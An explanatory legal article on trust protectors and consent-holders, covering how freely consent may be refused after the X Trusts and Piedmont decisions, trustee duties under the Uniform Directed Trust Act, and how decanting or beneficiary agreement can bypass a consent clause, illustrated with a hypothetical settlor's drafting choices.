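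In *Ron v. Ron* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld the dismissal of her claims against Stein. He was not her fiduciary, because she was not a beneficiary and had no other interest in the trust. The judges thought that he owed duties, at most, to the trust and the trustee. The decision is not binding precedent, and the children were not suing. Still, a protector is poorly placed to restrain a trustee to whom he owes duties. A drafter should state to whom the consent-holder owes duties, and should limit the power closely enough that nobody has to rely on those duties to prevent an obvious abuse.

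Marsh's trust raises a different problem because it is revocable. Her bank answers to her alone and, as Morley and Sitkoff note, must follow her directions even when they conflict with the trust's terms. Section 8 of the uniform act holds an outsider to a trustee's duties, so Reed's lawyer could argue that Orr must sign whatever Marsh asks him to sign, even though she appointed him to resist doing so. Her document should therefore state that Orr's task is to decide whether a change is her own free and considered choice, and that he must refuse unless he is satisfied that it is.

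Some settlors would rather free the consent-holder from fiduciary duty altogether, and the law varies on how far they can. In a 2013 Bermuda case, the protector was also the main beneficiary, and under the deed he owed no fiduciary duty to anyone. He refused consent when another beneficiary asked for the trust's accounts. The Court of Appeal held that he still had to decide in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries. But in 2017 a Delaware judge dismissed a complaint against an outside power-holder because the trust's terms made his role non-fiduciary.

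Under section 8 of the uniform act, a settlor can reduce an outsider's duties only as far as she could reduce a trustee's. Fiduciary status is worth keeping for most consent clauses because it gives a court clearer grounds to fill the office or remove its holder. An indemnity can address most of a volunteer's worries about liability.

### A protector who did nothing

McLean's mother, who became a trustee after Davis left, sued Ponder on the trust's behalf. She alleged that he had heard in 2000 that the trustees were misspending the money and had done nothing. The trial judge ruled for him without a trial, finding that he had no legal duty to supervise the trustees.

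In *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. Patrick Davis, P.C.* (Burrell, 2009), the Missouri Court of Appeals reversed that ruling. No Missouri statute then imposed specific duties on protectors, so any duty had to come from the relationship or the trust's wording. The trust gave Ponder authority "in a fiduciary capacity" and shielded him from liability for anything he did in good faith. Burrell inferred that Ponder might be liable for bad faith, and that the settlor might have expected him to remove a trustee who was working against the trust's purpose. The opinion did not decide whether he owed his duty to McLean or to the trust. A second judge agreed only reluctantly, warning that the right to remove trustees does not amount to a duty to do so.

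Before the trial in 2011, the judge took the middle position that Ponder had no obligation to monitor the trustees but could not ignore conduct that threatened the trust's purposes once he knew of it.

The claim then failed for lack of proof of loss. The trust's expert testified that Ponder should have removed the trustees in December 1999. The trustees had spent 22% of the fund in the last three months of that year, but that was before anyone had asked Ponder to act. No witness could say how much new trustees would have saved after that date. The judge ended the case at the close of the trust's evidence. In 2013, nine years after the lawsuit began, the appeal court upheld that decision on loss alone and did not rule on what Ponder's duty had been.

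A consent-holder's position is clearer than Ponder's because a proposal gives her something to decide. The uniform act's drafters expected that a settlor could make an outsider's duties begin at a particular moment, without requiring constant supervision the rest of the time. Marsh can provide that Orr need not watch over the trust but must consider and answer every proposal. If he wrongly approves a change, his signature connects him to the loss. If he wrongly refuses one, anyone who sues him will have to prove what would have happened had he approved it, much as McLean's mother had to prove what would have happened in her case. A deadline for his answer and a way to replace him will probably be more useful than a claim for damages.

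### What the trustee must do

Marsh's bank needs to know how to treat Orr's answer. An earlier rule, section 808(b) of the Uniform Trust Code, required trustees to follow an outsider's direction unless it was manifestly contrary to the trust's terms or the trustee knew it would be a serious breach of the outsider's duty. Morley and Sitkoff report that no state that legislated specifically on directed trusts had adopted this standard. The commission that wrote the code deleted the section in 2018 and referred states to the new act.

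The act's drafters considered two replacements. In Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota, the trustee had no liability for obeying the outsider. Read literally, those statutes would protect a trustee who sold trust property cheaply to the outsider's spouse, knowing the sale was a breach of duty. In Delaware, Illinois, Texas and Virginia, the trustee was liable only for wilful or intentional misconduct, and section 9 of the act follows them. The drafters doubted that courts would accept a trustee with no duty at all. In a 2002 Virginia case, a judge excused a trustee for not questioning an investment adviser's choices but held it liable for not warning the beneficiaries.

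The act does not define "wilful misconduct". Delaware's definition requires intentional wrongdoing that is malicious or is meant to defraud or to gain an unconscionable advantage. A bank would probably meet that definition if it accepted a consent it knew Reed had bought, but it would not if it merely thought Orr had judged badly.

The bank must also take reasonable care to check that an answer falls within the consent-holder's power. If the document requires written consent, the bank must not act on oral consent. A bank with reasonable doubts can ask a court for instructions.

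This lighter standard covers only how the trustee responds to the consent-holder, so her approval should not protect a trustee who proposes something foolish. The act does allow a settlor to let an outsider release a trustee from liability, but the release fails if the trustee committed wilful misconduct, obtained it improperly, or left the outsider unaware of the material facts. To keep the two powers separate, a clause should state that consent to a proposal does not release anyone from liability.

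Section 10 requires the trustee and the consent-holder to keep each other informed, and each may rely on what the other provides unless doing so would be wilful misconduct. The act does not require either to monitor the other. When Morley and Sitkoff wrote in 2018, most state statutes did not address information sharing, and Illinois's required only the outsider to communicate. Marsh's draft already requires her to send Orr the text of a change and her reasons. It should also require the bank to tell him anything it knows that is relevant to the change or her reasons, such as that she has begun visiting the branch with Reed.

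The states also differed on whether a protector is a fiduciary. The older uniform code presumed that anyone with a power to direct a trust was a fiduciary, unless they were a beneficiary. Missouri adopted that rule, and the Texas *Property Code* applies it to charitable trusts. Illinois, New Hampshire and Virginia made fiduciary status mandatory, while Alaska, like South Dakota, presumed that a protector was not a fiduciary. In Delaware, a protector was a fiduciary unless the settlor chose otherwise, so a consent-holder could, oddly, owe weaker duties than the trustee who obeyed her.

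Whether the uniform act applies depends on a trust's principal place of administration, so moving a trust can change the consent-holder's duties even if its terms stay the same. A settlor who cares about those duties should write them into the trust and require the consent-holder's agreement to any move.

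## Deciding how freely consent may be refused

Helen Marsh's document would require David Orr to refuse a change unless it is her own free and considered choice. Most consent clauses contain no such instruction. The X family's deeds, for instance, contain nothing on how the protectors should decide, so it is unclear what should happen when the trustees propose something lawful that the protectors think unwise.

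Lawyers have given two answers to how freely protectors may refuse consent. In the narrow role, protectors may check only whether a proposal is lawful and rational, meaning that a reasonable and properly informed trustee could make it. If it is, they must consent. In the wider role, they may also refuse because they think the proposal is wrong on its merits. Protectors in either role can stop a breach of trust. The choice of role matters when a proposal is defensible but the protectors think it is bad, and most serious disagreements are probably about such proposals.

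### Two thirds to one third

The X family has two branches, the A branch descended from Mr X's son and the B branch from his daughter. In 2017 the trustees began proposing to divide the trusts' billions of pounds between the branches, with a starting point of two thirds for A and one third for B. Parts of the plan needed the protectors' consent.

The protectors, two Jersey companies, could not tell whether the trustees meant the division to be revocable. They feared that the family company's shares would lose value unless the new holders agreed to vote together and to offer shares to one another before selling to outsiders. They also thought the division was unfair. In August 2020 they told the other parties that they would probably refuse consent.

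The trustees had already asked the Supreme Court of Bermuda to approve their preliminary proposals. In October it approved them in principle, but the trustees still could not go ahead. In January 2021 they asked the same court whether the protectors could refuse consent on the merits. The A branch argued for the narrow role and the B branch for the wider one. The trustees and protectors were officially neutral, though according to *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (Gloster, 2023), the protectors' submissions in effect supported the B branch.

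The first judge chose the narrow role in September 2021. Bermuda's Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in February 2023, with Gloster giving the main judgment. On 19 March 2026 the Privy Council unanimously reversed them.

### The case for the narrow role

Gloster argued mainly that the trustees run the trust and the protectors watch over them. In one of her examples, the trustees rationally decide to pay capital to one beneficiary. The protectors, also rationally, refuse consent because they think a second beneficiary should receive something too. Nobody receives anything, so Gloster concluded that the protectors have in effect made the decision themselves. In another example, the trustees want to pay for a young woman's university education, although the settlor had insisted that it would be a waste and that she should receive nothing until she married. Gloster found it very surprising that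 protectors could block the payment for the settlor's reason when the trustees had already weighed that reason and decided otherwise.

She was also concerned about duplication. A trustee may take advice, consult the family and reach a decision, and the protector may then repeat the same work, perhaps days before a shareholders' vote. Protectors with the narrow role might need advice too, but they would have less to decide.

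Another worry was that the wider role could lead to deadlock, because it does not determine who prevails when trustees and protectors are both rational but disagree. Under the narrow role, a court can settle the dispute by asking whether reasonable trustees could make the proposal.

One objection to the narrow role is that it leaves protectors with little to do, since a court can make the same check. Gloster replied that protectors know the family. They can tell distant trustees about a beneficiary's circumstances or the settlor's wishes, and make sure the trustees consider these before the decision is final. This may avoid a court hearing. It is a reasonable defence of the narrow role, but it does not help a protector who has passed on everything he knows and still thinks the trustees are making a serious mistake.

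The Bermuda judges found support for the narrower role in the rest of the deed, such as terms that let the protectors waive their consent and let the trustees proceed if the protectors disagreed among themselves. Clarke, the court's president, thought the word "protector" more naturally described someone who guards beneficiaries against a breach of trust. The first judge had accepted, though, that "at first blush" the wording favoured the wider role.

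### Why silence left the protectors free

Briggs and Richards, writing for all five judges in the Privy Council, rejected the choice between two ready-made roles. They held that where a deed gives someone a precisely defined veto but does not address its use, the court should ask "what if any constraints did the trust instrument actually impose". It should then add any constraints that the general law imposes.

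They explained that requiring someone's consent generally places almost no limit on that person's freedom to refuse, except perhaps a duty of good faith. They compared this to a lease under which a tenant needs the landlord's consent to transfer the lease, make improvements or keep a pet. The landlord need not be reasonable unless a statute or the lease requires it. Anyone who wants a reasonableness test therefore has to find one in a statute or in the document that requires consent.

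The A branch could still argue that the deed had a gap for the court to fill. Briggs and Richards answered that most apparent gaps are deliberate, "even (perhaps especially)" in carefully prepared documents. They traced the principle to an 1844 case in which the judge presumed that parties who write down some conditions have written down all of them. A settlor might well prefer to trust a protector's good sense rather than write rules. A court adds an unwritten term only if the document cannot work without it or the term is too obvious to need stating. The X trusts could work without the narrow role, which was hard to call obvious when judges had disagreed about it.

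Courts are especially cautious when interpreting a trust deed, because skilled drafters prepare it to last for decades and people who had no part in writing it depend on its terms. Background facts that those people could not easily discover therefore carry less weight than the words. A court may consider practical consequences, but it needs some wording on which to base a narrower reading. Briggs and Richards found no such wording, and so "simply no peg on which to hang the Narrow Role".

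The A branch's counsel argued that the beneficiaries were entitled only to lawful conduct by the trustees, so protectors could enforce nothing more. But he accepted that a settlor could expressly give protectors the wider role, which would be impossible if his argument were right. Briggs and Richards held that beneficiaries are entitled to the whole arrangement the settlor made, including a second judgement by the protectors on the largest decisions.

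On duplication, they saw no evidence that the wider role was slow where it operated. A trustee who consults the protector while developing a proposal should avoid most of the delay, and any extra cost would be small beside the X family's wealth. Cost matters more to a modest trust. Macfarlanes' *The role of the protector*, a commentary by the law firm that acted for the A branch, warns that in many trusts the protector's powers may no longer be worth the cost. The firm was on the losing side, but a settlor with a small fund should still consider whether to pay for two sets of advice on every proposal.

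Briggs and Richards accepted that deadlock could happen and regarded it as part of the design, because the wider role exists to stop major transactions that the protector considers inappropriate. Gloster's first example, in which neither beneficiary is paid, accurately describes how a veto works, and a settlor who asks for a veto presumably wants it to work that way.

The deed's terms also supported the wider role. They required consent only for payments of capital and dealings in important shares. A settlor who wanted protectors to catch unlawful acts would more likely have required consent for all the trustees' decisions, and might have required the protectors to be trust lawyers. Briggs and Richards thought the waiver and split-vote terms also supported the wider role, since it would be odd to let trustees proceed when one protector thought their plan unlawful. Another family's deed might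 lack these terms, but the main argument, that silence imposes no constraint, does not depend on them.

### What a fiduciary still may not do

If a clause doesn't say when consent may be refused, a fiduciary has less freedom to refuse than a landlord does, because the duties on profit, conflicts of interest and proper purpose still apply. Courts determine a power's purpose from objective evidence of what the settlor intended when the trust was made, under the Privy Council's 2022 decision in *Grand View v Wong*.

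The duties limit the reasons protectors may act on but still let them judge the merits. Suppose a professional protector would lose its yearly fee if the trustees divided up the fund and closed the trust. It could refuse consent because it thought the shares unfair, but not to protect its fee or merely to please the settlor.

Even the B branch's counsel accepted that the protectors had to act in good faith and rationally, in what they believed to be the beneficiaries' best interests. They also had to consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones. So a protector who refused without reading the proposal, or because of a family quarrel, could be challenged even in the wider role.

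Some families have reacted to the decision by asking to make the protector's power personal, so that he can refuse for any reason. Macfarlanes advises against this in most cases, because there may be nothing anyone can do if he then uses the power improperly. It makes an exception mainly for a protector who is also the settlor.

### Refusing without dictating

A consent-holder who can refuse any proposal may try to dictate the one that succeeds. In *Piedmont*, a 2021 case about two family trusts, the Royal Court of Jersey had to decide how far she can go. According to Carey Olsen's *Protectors' powers to consent to or veto trustee decisions* (2021), the beneficiaries agreed to end both trusts but disagreed about what share each should receive. The settlors had left various letters of wishes, and the beneficiaries were tax resident in different places, which affected how much each could receive.

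The trustees made a proposal in November 2019, and the protector refused to consent to it. In September 2020 the protector emailed them to suggest a different distribution. The trustees reconsidered and made new proposals in early 2021. These were very different from the protector's suggestion, but the protector consented anyway. The adult grandchildren complained that the protector had exceeded its role by judging the merits and putting forward its own figures.

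Sir Michael Birt, giving the court's judgment, rejected both complaints. He asked why a settlor would appoint a trusted friend to judge questions of rationality that a lawyer could judge better. Trustees might, for example, decide to give a large sum to a young grandchild. That would probably be rational, but it is just the sort of decision a settlor would want a protector to be able to stop. Birt wrote that a protector with only the narrow role would be "helpless".

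But Birt held that a protector has less freedom than a trustee. The trustee decides what to propose, and a protector misuses the veto by saying he will consent only to his own preferred plan. A protector may often have to consent to a proposal that benefits someone even though he would have chosen differently. The September email was acceptable because it made a suggestion and left the decision to the trustees, as the protector's later consent to a different plan confirmed. Birt encouraged trustees and protectors to discuss a proposal and try to agree. Bedell Cristin's *Jersey Court declines to follow Bermuda Court on the role of protectors* (2021) reports that a protector is also entitled to understand the trustee's reasons before deciding.

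Gloster thought this compromise unstable, because a protector who can refuse everything, and who may also explain what would satisfy him, can wait until the trustees give in. She wanted a clear line between refusals that a protector may make and those that trustees may challenge. The line in *Piedmont* is hard to police, because a cautious protector can dictate terms without stating that he will accept only one outcome. But refusing several different proposals for reasons that all lead to one outcome would be good evidence of dictation.

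A clause can produce that evidence by requiring the consent-holder to give written reasons for each refusal that address the specific proposal. It can also let her suggest changes, but state that the person proposing the amendment need not accept them. Under such a clause, if Marsh's bank proposes to lower the age at which her nieces receive capital, Orr could write that he thinks the younger niece is not ready and that smaller payments would worry him less. He could not reply that he will sign only a text he has drafted himself.

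### What a court can do about a refusal

Trustees who face an unusually important decision can ask a court to approve it before they act. Lawyers call this approval a blessing. Holland and Walton, lawyers writing about a later Jersey case, say that to get a blessing the trustees must have decided in good faith, reached a decision open to a reasonable and properly instructed trustee, and had no conflict of interest that undermined it. A blessing protects the trustees against later complaints about the decision, but it does not supply a missing consent, as the X family's trustees found.

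A court can overturn a refusal that is irrational or legally flawed, as Birt recognised in *Piedmont* and the offshore law firm Appleby repeats in its commentary on the 2026 decision. The case is harder when trustee and protector have both behaved properly. Birt noted that a court can break a deadlock among trustees who must act unanimously, and that it might arguably do the same between a trustee and a protector if the deadlock was seriously harming the beneficiaries. He had heard no argument on this and left it undecided.

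The deadlock came before the same court in 2024 in *Summit Services*, the case that Holland and Walton describe. The trusts held about £75 million, mostly in property and cash. The trustee had divided most of it among the families of the settlor's four sons, but one son's children, H, J and K, could not agree. H and J said that their late father had wanted K and her family to receive a fixed £1.8 million and the two of them to share the rest. They also relied on their culture's customs. The trustee decided on three equal shares, but the protector, a company run by the son of the settlor's friend, refused consent.

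The court approved the equal division but would not order the protector to agree. The trustee had raised the refusal only in its written argument, not in a formal application, and the court left the choice between the narrow and wider roles to the Privy Council. It said, however, that where a protector had acted properly, a court could direct further discussion or break the deadlock by directing how the protector used its power. This goes beyond *Piedmont*, but the court did not use its power to give such directions, so the extent of that power is untested. The court thought this protector had behaved like a second trustee, perhaps out of family loyalty. Collas Crill's *In The Representation Of Summit Services* (2024) reports that the court encouraged the protector to reconsider.

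Trustees can also surrender their discretion, asking the court to decide for them. In the X family's case, the two branches disagreed about whether a court that accepted a surrender could then override the protectors, and Gloster did not need to resolve this. Macfarlanes describes surrender as a last resort. A court may decline to take over the decision, and it is unclear whether the court's decision would bind a protector who has not surrendered its own power.

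Statutes may offer another way round a refusal. Section 57 of England's Trustee Act 1925 allows a court to authorise a transaction that is expedient for the trust, and in a 1932 case a judge used it for a sale when the trustees could not obtain a required consent. The section covers management and administration, so a court cannot use it to change who benefits. Bermuda's equivalent, section 47 of its own act, can also be used to alter beneficial interests. Gloster left open whether any of these provisions can defeat a protector's considered refusal.

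Courts have occasionally dispensed with consent. In a 2020 Jersey case, a trustee wanted to pay a beneficiary £50,000 for reasons too confidential to share with the protectors. The court was sure the protectors would have approved had they known the reasons, and it allowed the payment without their consent. Because they had not refused, the case does not show that a court would set aside a refusal by protectors who knew the facts.

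A stalemate over an amendment may not need a court, because it usually leaves workable terms in force, and the settlor may have wanted that result. The B branch's counsel objected to the word "deadlock" for this reason, arguing that a refusal gives effect to the settlor's choice. A consent clause for amendments can adopt this view by stating that a refusal leaves the existing terms in place and is not a failure for a court to repair. With such a clause, a court could still correct an abuse, but a judge would have good reason to leave an honest refusal alone.

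Much about the wider role is still unsettled. Macfarlanes asks whether a protector must repeat the trustee's whole process, whether she may approve any acceptable decision or only the one she would have made, and how to tell a search for common ground from holding the trustee to ransom. *Piedmont* suggests that she may approve any acceptable decision. Macfarlanes also points out that a refusal shortly before a tax deadline or a shareholders' vote is final, because there is no time for a second proposal.

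A protector might ask the court to bless her own refusal. Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse?* (2026) predicts that such applications will stay rare, because few refusals are momentous and the trustee would often contest the application to defend its own decision. It says a protector is more likely to agree to a momentous proposal on condition that the trustee has it blessed. A protector can go to court herself, though. Bedell Cristin's *Royal Court of Guernsey blesses "onshoring" of trusts for non-financial benefit* (2026) describes a corporate protector that obtained approval to replace the Guernsey trustees of trusts worth about £192 million with a trustee resident in the United Kingdom. The protector was using a power to remove trustees, not a veto.

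### Where the decision applies

The Privy Council decided an appeal from Bermuda, and its decision binds the courts there. Its judgments carry great weight in English courts but do not ordinarily bind them. English courts will probably follow this one, since all five judges also sat on the UK Supreme Court and English law governs 51 of the 73 trusts in the case. An English judge had already held in 2020 that a protector was not confined to reviewing the trustees' decision, but on the theory that protector and trustee held a joint power. Gloster considered that theory wrong, and Birt also treated the protector's decision as separate from the trustee's.

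Jersey had reached much the same position in *Piedmont*. Mondaq's *A v C [2026] UKPC 11* reports that Guernsey's Royal Court declined to settle the point in a 2025 case, and predicts that the island will follow Jersey. In the Cayman Islands, Kawaley (2024), who had been the first judge in the X family's case, gave directions for a new trust whose proposed terms explicitly conferred wide powers of consent. Drafters who spell out such powers need to worry much less about the default rule.

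In the United States, each state decides this question for itself, and no leading decision seems to have chosen between the narrow and wider roles in those terms. The nearest authority is a Barbados tax case, decided by the Privy Council in the early 1960s, about a Massachusetts trust that the settlor could revoke only with the trustees' consent. Experts on both sides agreed that the trust's terms gave the trustees complete discretion, as long as they acted honestly and from a proper motive. This resembles the wider role, and revoking a trust is closer to amending it than making a payment is. Gloster found the case of little help because it depended on the terms of that trust.

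The Uniform Directed Trust Act probably favours the wider role too, because it holds a consent-holder to a trustee's duties, and a trustee with discretion must use its own judgement. Still, an American drafter should settle the point with one sentence in the document rather than rely on this inference.

### One proposal under four wordings

Suppose Marsh has died and her trust is now irrevocable. The bank must hold each niece's capital until she is thirty, but it may amend the terms with Orr's consent. It proposes to lower the age to twenty-five. The younger niece, who is twenty-six, would receive her share at once and wants to put it into a friend's restaurant. Both nieces agree to the amendment, and the bank has taken advice and considered the risks. Orr accepts that a reasonable trustee could make the change, but he thinks the younger niece will lose the money.

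Orr's answer depends on the wording of the clause. If he must not withhold consent unreasonably, a court can examine his reasons more closely than if he were simply a fiduciary with a free choice. If the clause only has him check that a change is legal, his opinion of the restaurant is irrelevant. Listed criteria give the most predictable answer but miss whatever the settlor did not foresee. Marsh could list changes that Orr must always refuse and expressly leave every other change to Orr's own view of the merits. This is probably the best choice for a settlor who wants the terms to hold.

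| Wording | What Orr decides | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent: "The bank may amend only with the consent-holder's prior written consent." | Whether the change is good for the nieces, in his own honest judgement | He may refuse, and the age stays at thirty | A court outside Bermuda and Jersey might still choose the narrow role |
| "… and the consent-holder must not unreasonably withhold consent." | Whether he has a reason that a sensible person in his place could accept | He can probably refuse, because his fear for the money is sensible | The bank can sue over each refusal, and he may give way to avoid the cost |
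| Legality check only: "The consent-holder must consent if the change is lawful and a reasonable, properly informed trustee could make it." | Whether the bank has acted lawfully and considered the relevant facts | He must consent, and the younger niece receives her share | He cannot stop a lawful mistake |
| Listed criteria: "The consent-holder must refuse any change that pays capital to a niece before she is thirty, adds a beneficiary or reduces a niece's share, and must consent to any other lawful change." | Whether the change is on the list | He must refuse, even if he comes to like the restaurant | He must approve a change that lets the bank lend her the same money |

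## Closing the other ways to change the terms

Orr can keep the age at which Marsh's nieces receive their capital at thirty only if nobody can lower it without his consent. American law usually gives the bank and the nieces several ways to try. The North Carolina General Statutes Commission's *Proposed Comments for DN 20-3* (2022) reprints that state's definition of a trust's terms. Under it, what the settlor wrote can be amended by a court, the parties to a settlement agreement, the settlor and all the beneficiaries together, or a trustee with a statutory power. None of them has to use the amendment clause, so a consent requirement that appears only in that clause may not bind them.

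### Decanting

Decanting is the transfer of a trust's property into a second trust with different terms. It relies on the trustee's power to pay out capital. The argument is that a trustee who may give a beneficiary the whole fund may also take the lesser step of moving it into a new trust for her on different terms.

Florida's Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1940. In 1932, Margarita Phipps had created a trust for her four children, with her husband and a trust company as trustees. Her husband could direct payment of the fund to any one or more of the children or their descendants, in whatever shares he chose. In 1939 he directed the trustees to move it into a second trust for the same family, with slightly different terms that allowed one son to leave his wife an income. The company doubted that he had this power and went to court. Terrell (1940), in *Phipps v. Palm Beach Trust Co*,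 held that a power to give property outright includes a power to give something less, "unless the donor clearly indicates a contrary intent".

A trustee can sometimes remove a safeguard by decanting, which means moving a trust's property into a new trust with different terms. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered this in *Morse v. Kraft* (2013), which concerned a 1982 trust for the four sons of Robert and Myra Kraft. The sons were children in 1982, and nobody could know how well they would judge money matters, so only a trustee with no personal interest could decide what to pay them. Thirty years later they were in their forties, and their trustee, Richard Morse, was eighty-one. He wanted to move the property into new trusts that would let each son serve as a trustee with power over payments from his own fund. A tax exemption depended on whether the 1982 terms already allowed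 this without the approval of a court or a beneficiary. The court found that they did, and observed that a trustee who can decant has authority "to amend an unamendable trust", though he must still act as a fiduciary.

Nobody in the Kraft family objected, and the change may well have been sensible. But Morse could remove a restriction on who made decisions without using any power to amend, and a trustee might remove a consent-holder the same way.

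The court relied on the wording of the 1982 trust. It declined to adopt the Boston Bar Association's argument that every trustee inherently has a decanting power, according to the association's *Richard Morse, Trustee v. Jonathan A. Kraft, et al* (2013). Where decanting rests on judge-made law like this, a settlor can prevent it by making her intention clear, but statutes can require more.

### The uniform act

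The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Trust Decanting Act* (2015) is a model statute that thirteen states had adopted by March 2023, according to a submission to the Kansas Legislature (2023). A Massachusetts committee has also recommended adopting it (Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act relative to the Massachusetts Uniform Trust Decanting Act*, 2025). The act covers irrevocable private trusts and trusts that the settlor can revoke only with the agreement of the trustee or of someone with an adverse interest. Orr is neither, so the act does not cover Marsh's trust until Marsh dies.

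The act gives the decanting power to whoever has discretion to pay out capital, usually the trustee. The scope of the power depends on how wide that discretion is. If the trustee may pay out capital only under a measurable standard, such as a beneficiary's health or education, it has limited discretion, and each beneficiary's interests in the second trust must be substantially similar to those in the first. The trustee can still change administrative terms.

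A trustee that may pay capital as it thinks best has expanded discretion. It can reduce a beneficiary's share or remove her, as long as it adds no new beneficiaries and does not change vested interests, such as a fixed right to yearly income.

Limited discretion is enough to put Orr's veto at risk. The veto gives neither niece any money, so a court would probably treat it as an administrative term, which the bank could leave out of the second trust. The act also allows a trustee to reallocate fiduciary powers among protectors, advisers and others, so the bank might give the veto to someone less likely to use it.

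The trustee must give notice at least sixty days before it decants. Under the Uniform Law Commission's text, the notice includes both trust documents and the proposed date. It goes to:

- the settlor, if she is alive
- beneficiaries who can receive payments now, or would if the current interests or the trust ended
- anyone who can remove the trustee, or who already has a power to choose who receives trust property
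- every other fiduciary of the first trust and every fiduciary of the second
- in some trusts with a charitable interest, the attorney general.

Any of these people can ask a court to stop the decanting, but the trustee needs nobody's consent. Orr would receive notice because he is a fiduciary. If Marsh had freed him from fiduciary duty, he would probably have no right to notice unless he could also remove the bank. Even if he is entitled to notice, a failure to notify him does not undo the decanting if the trustee took reasonable care to notify everyone.

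The trustee must also use the power as a fiduciary and in line with the first trust's purposes. According to the act's official comments, the trustee need not follow the literal terms, since decanting by definition changes them, but must serve the settlor's broader purposes, or what she would probably have wanted if she had foreseen the present circumstances. This duty helps Orr only if a judge can tell that independent consent was one of Marsh's purposes.

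### What section 15 demands of the drafter

Under section 15, a settlor can forbid or restrict decanting only by doing so expressly. A general ban on amendment or revocation does not stop it, nor does a spendthrift clause, which prevents a beneficiary from transferring her interest. The comments give the example of a trust that must always have a trustee who is a lawyer or accountant. A trustee can remove that requirement by decanting, unless the trust document adds that nobody may use a decanting power to modify it.

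The comments also state that conditions on a protector's power to modify a trust's terms do not apply to decanting unless they expressly mention decanting or a similar statutory power. By the same reasoning, the clause "The bank may amend only with the consent-holder's prior written consent" probably would not stop the bank from decanting without that consent. The word "only" limits how the bank may use its power under the clause, but its decanting power comes from the statute.

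Marsh's longer draft excluded any other method, "including one that a statute would otherwise allow". That wording comes closer, but it appears in a sentence about how Marsh herself may amend. Under the comments, the wording should refer expressly to the act, or to a trustee's power under state law to distribute capital to another trust or to modify the trust. A judge could rule either way on whether hers qualifies.

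Once the document does refer to decanting, the act enforces its conditions. One example in the comments is a requirement that a particular third party approve any decanting, which is what Marsh needs. She could forbid decanting altogether, but requiring Orr's consent would still allow uses she might welcome. If a niece became disabled, for instance, the act would let the bank decant her share into a trust designed to preserve her government benefits.

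Section 15 also requires the second trust to repeat any express prohibition or restriction on decanting. Otherwise a trustee could decant once to delete the restriction and again to make the change it had prevented. If the trustee leaves the restriction out, section 22 treats the second trust as containing it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Trust limitation on decanting* and the Vermont General Assembly's section of the same name follow the model almost word for word. In the North Carolina General Assembly's version, the duty to repeat a term covers restrictions but does not mention prohibitions. A settlor there who protects a clause with a prohibition should therefore state in the trust that any new trust must repeat the prohibition.

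In one case the act requires a protector's consent even if the trust document does not. The trustee of a trust for an animal's care may decant only if the animal's protector agrees in a signed record, presumably because an animal, unlike a human beneficiary, cannot defend its own interests.

Powers to dismiss the trustee also have special protection. Under section 18, a trustee cannot by decanting alter someone's power to remove or replace it unless one of three conditions is met:

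- The holder consents, and the change affects only him.
- The holder and the qualified beneficiaries consent, and another person receives a substantially similar power.
- A court approves, and another person receives a substantially similar power.

A power to remove the trustee only for cause is not similar to a power to remove it for any reason. Orr therefore gains some protection if Marsh lets him replace the bank with another independent trustee. He would be entitled to notice whether or not he was a fiduciary, and the bank would risk dismissal if it dropped his veto. Orr would probably owe no fiduciary duties in using the power to replace the bank, so Marsh should limit the grounds for dismissal.

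The uniform decanting act does not displace other states' statutes or judge-made law, and a trust that moves into a state that has adopted the act comes under it. A clause that names one state's statute may therefore not cover the one the trustee uses.

### When courts undo a decanting

In New Hampshire, trustees used decanting to eliminate three people's future interests in two trusts made in 2004. State law expressly allowed a second trust to leave out beneficiaries, according to McLane Middleton's *Decanting Irrevocable Trusts in NH*. But Justia's *Hodges & Johnson* reports that the trial judge declared the transfers void from the start and removed two co-trustees, because the trustees had not considered the three people's interests at all. The state's Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2017. Midpage, a case database, attributes the result to the trustees' duty of impartiality among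 beneficiaries.

That duty would help Marsh's younger niece if the bank cut her out without considering her, but it would do little for Orr if the bank carefully considered both nieces and they both wanted him gone.

The main question in a Delaware case was whether the trustees had the power to decant at all. In 2012 Ildiko Juhasz de Tesak created a California trust that paid her the income for life. At her death, 55% of the capital would go into a trust for her daughter Niki and 45% into one for Niki's husband, Darren Rushin. Darren wanted equal shares, divided at once if the couple divorced. He hired a lawyer, who prepared a second trust but warned him that the first might not give Ildiko the power to pay out capital, which Delaware's decanting statute required her to have. Darren went ahead anyway. On Christmas Eve 2014, Ildiko moved the trust to Delaware and appointed Comerica, a bank,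 as co-trustee, and they decanted it. Ildiko, Niki and Darren all signed statements that they consented or did not object.

Niki and Darren began divorce proceedings in 2018, and the next year Comerica asked the court whether the decanting was void. Glasscock (2021, *In the Matter of the Niki and Darren Irrevocable Trust*) refused the trustees' request to set it aside, without deciding whether it was lawful. The trustees had carried out the decanting themselves, and Glasscock would not let Ildiko profit at Darren's expense from an unlawful act of her own.

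Niki then made her own claim. After a trial, Glasscock ruled in July 2024 that the decanting was a "null act" because Ildiko had no power over the capital, and that the property should be treated as never having left the first trust. In a later opinion in the same case, David (2025) dismissed Darren's claims against the others because Darren had orchestrated the scheme, and ordered the parties to trace the assets.

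It took almost ten years to establish that the decanting had no effect, even though everyone had signed. Trustees who carry out a bad decanting may be unable to ask a court to reverse it, so it helps to have someone independent examine the plan first. A consent-holder can do this, but one who signs carelessly may find the result as hard to challenge as Ildiko did.

Courts may give outsiders less help. The Boston Bar Association's *Ferri v. Powell-Ferri* describes a 2017 Massachusetts decision that allowed trustees to decant during a beneficiary's divorce, although this took the trust's assets out of the marital estate. The court left open whether decanting would be invalid if its only purpose was to deprive the spouse. If a trust doesn't mention decanting, a protector, who is also an outsider, may have to prove a similarly improper motive.

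### Agreement among the people with an interest

Section 411(a) of the Uniform Trust Code lets a living settlor and all the beneficiaries change an irrevocable trust together. In West Virginia's version, a court must approve the change once it finds that they all consent. In Utah's, their consent alone is enough. Neither version requires the agreement of a protector, who, unlike the settlor and beneficiaries, has no money at stake.

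West Virginia also lets someone with a power of attorney consent for the settlor if either the power of attorney or the trust expressly authorises it. A settlor with Marsh's worries should leave this authority out of both documents, or someone like Paul Reed might obtain it.

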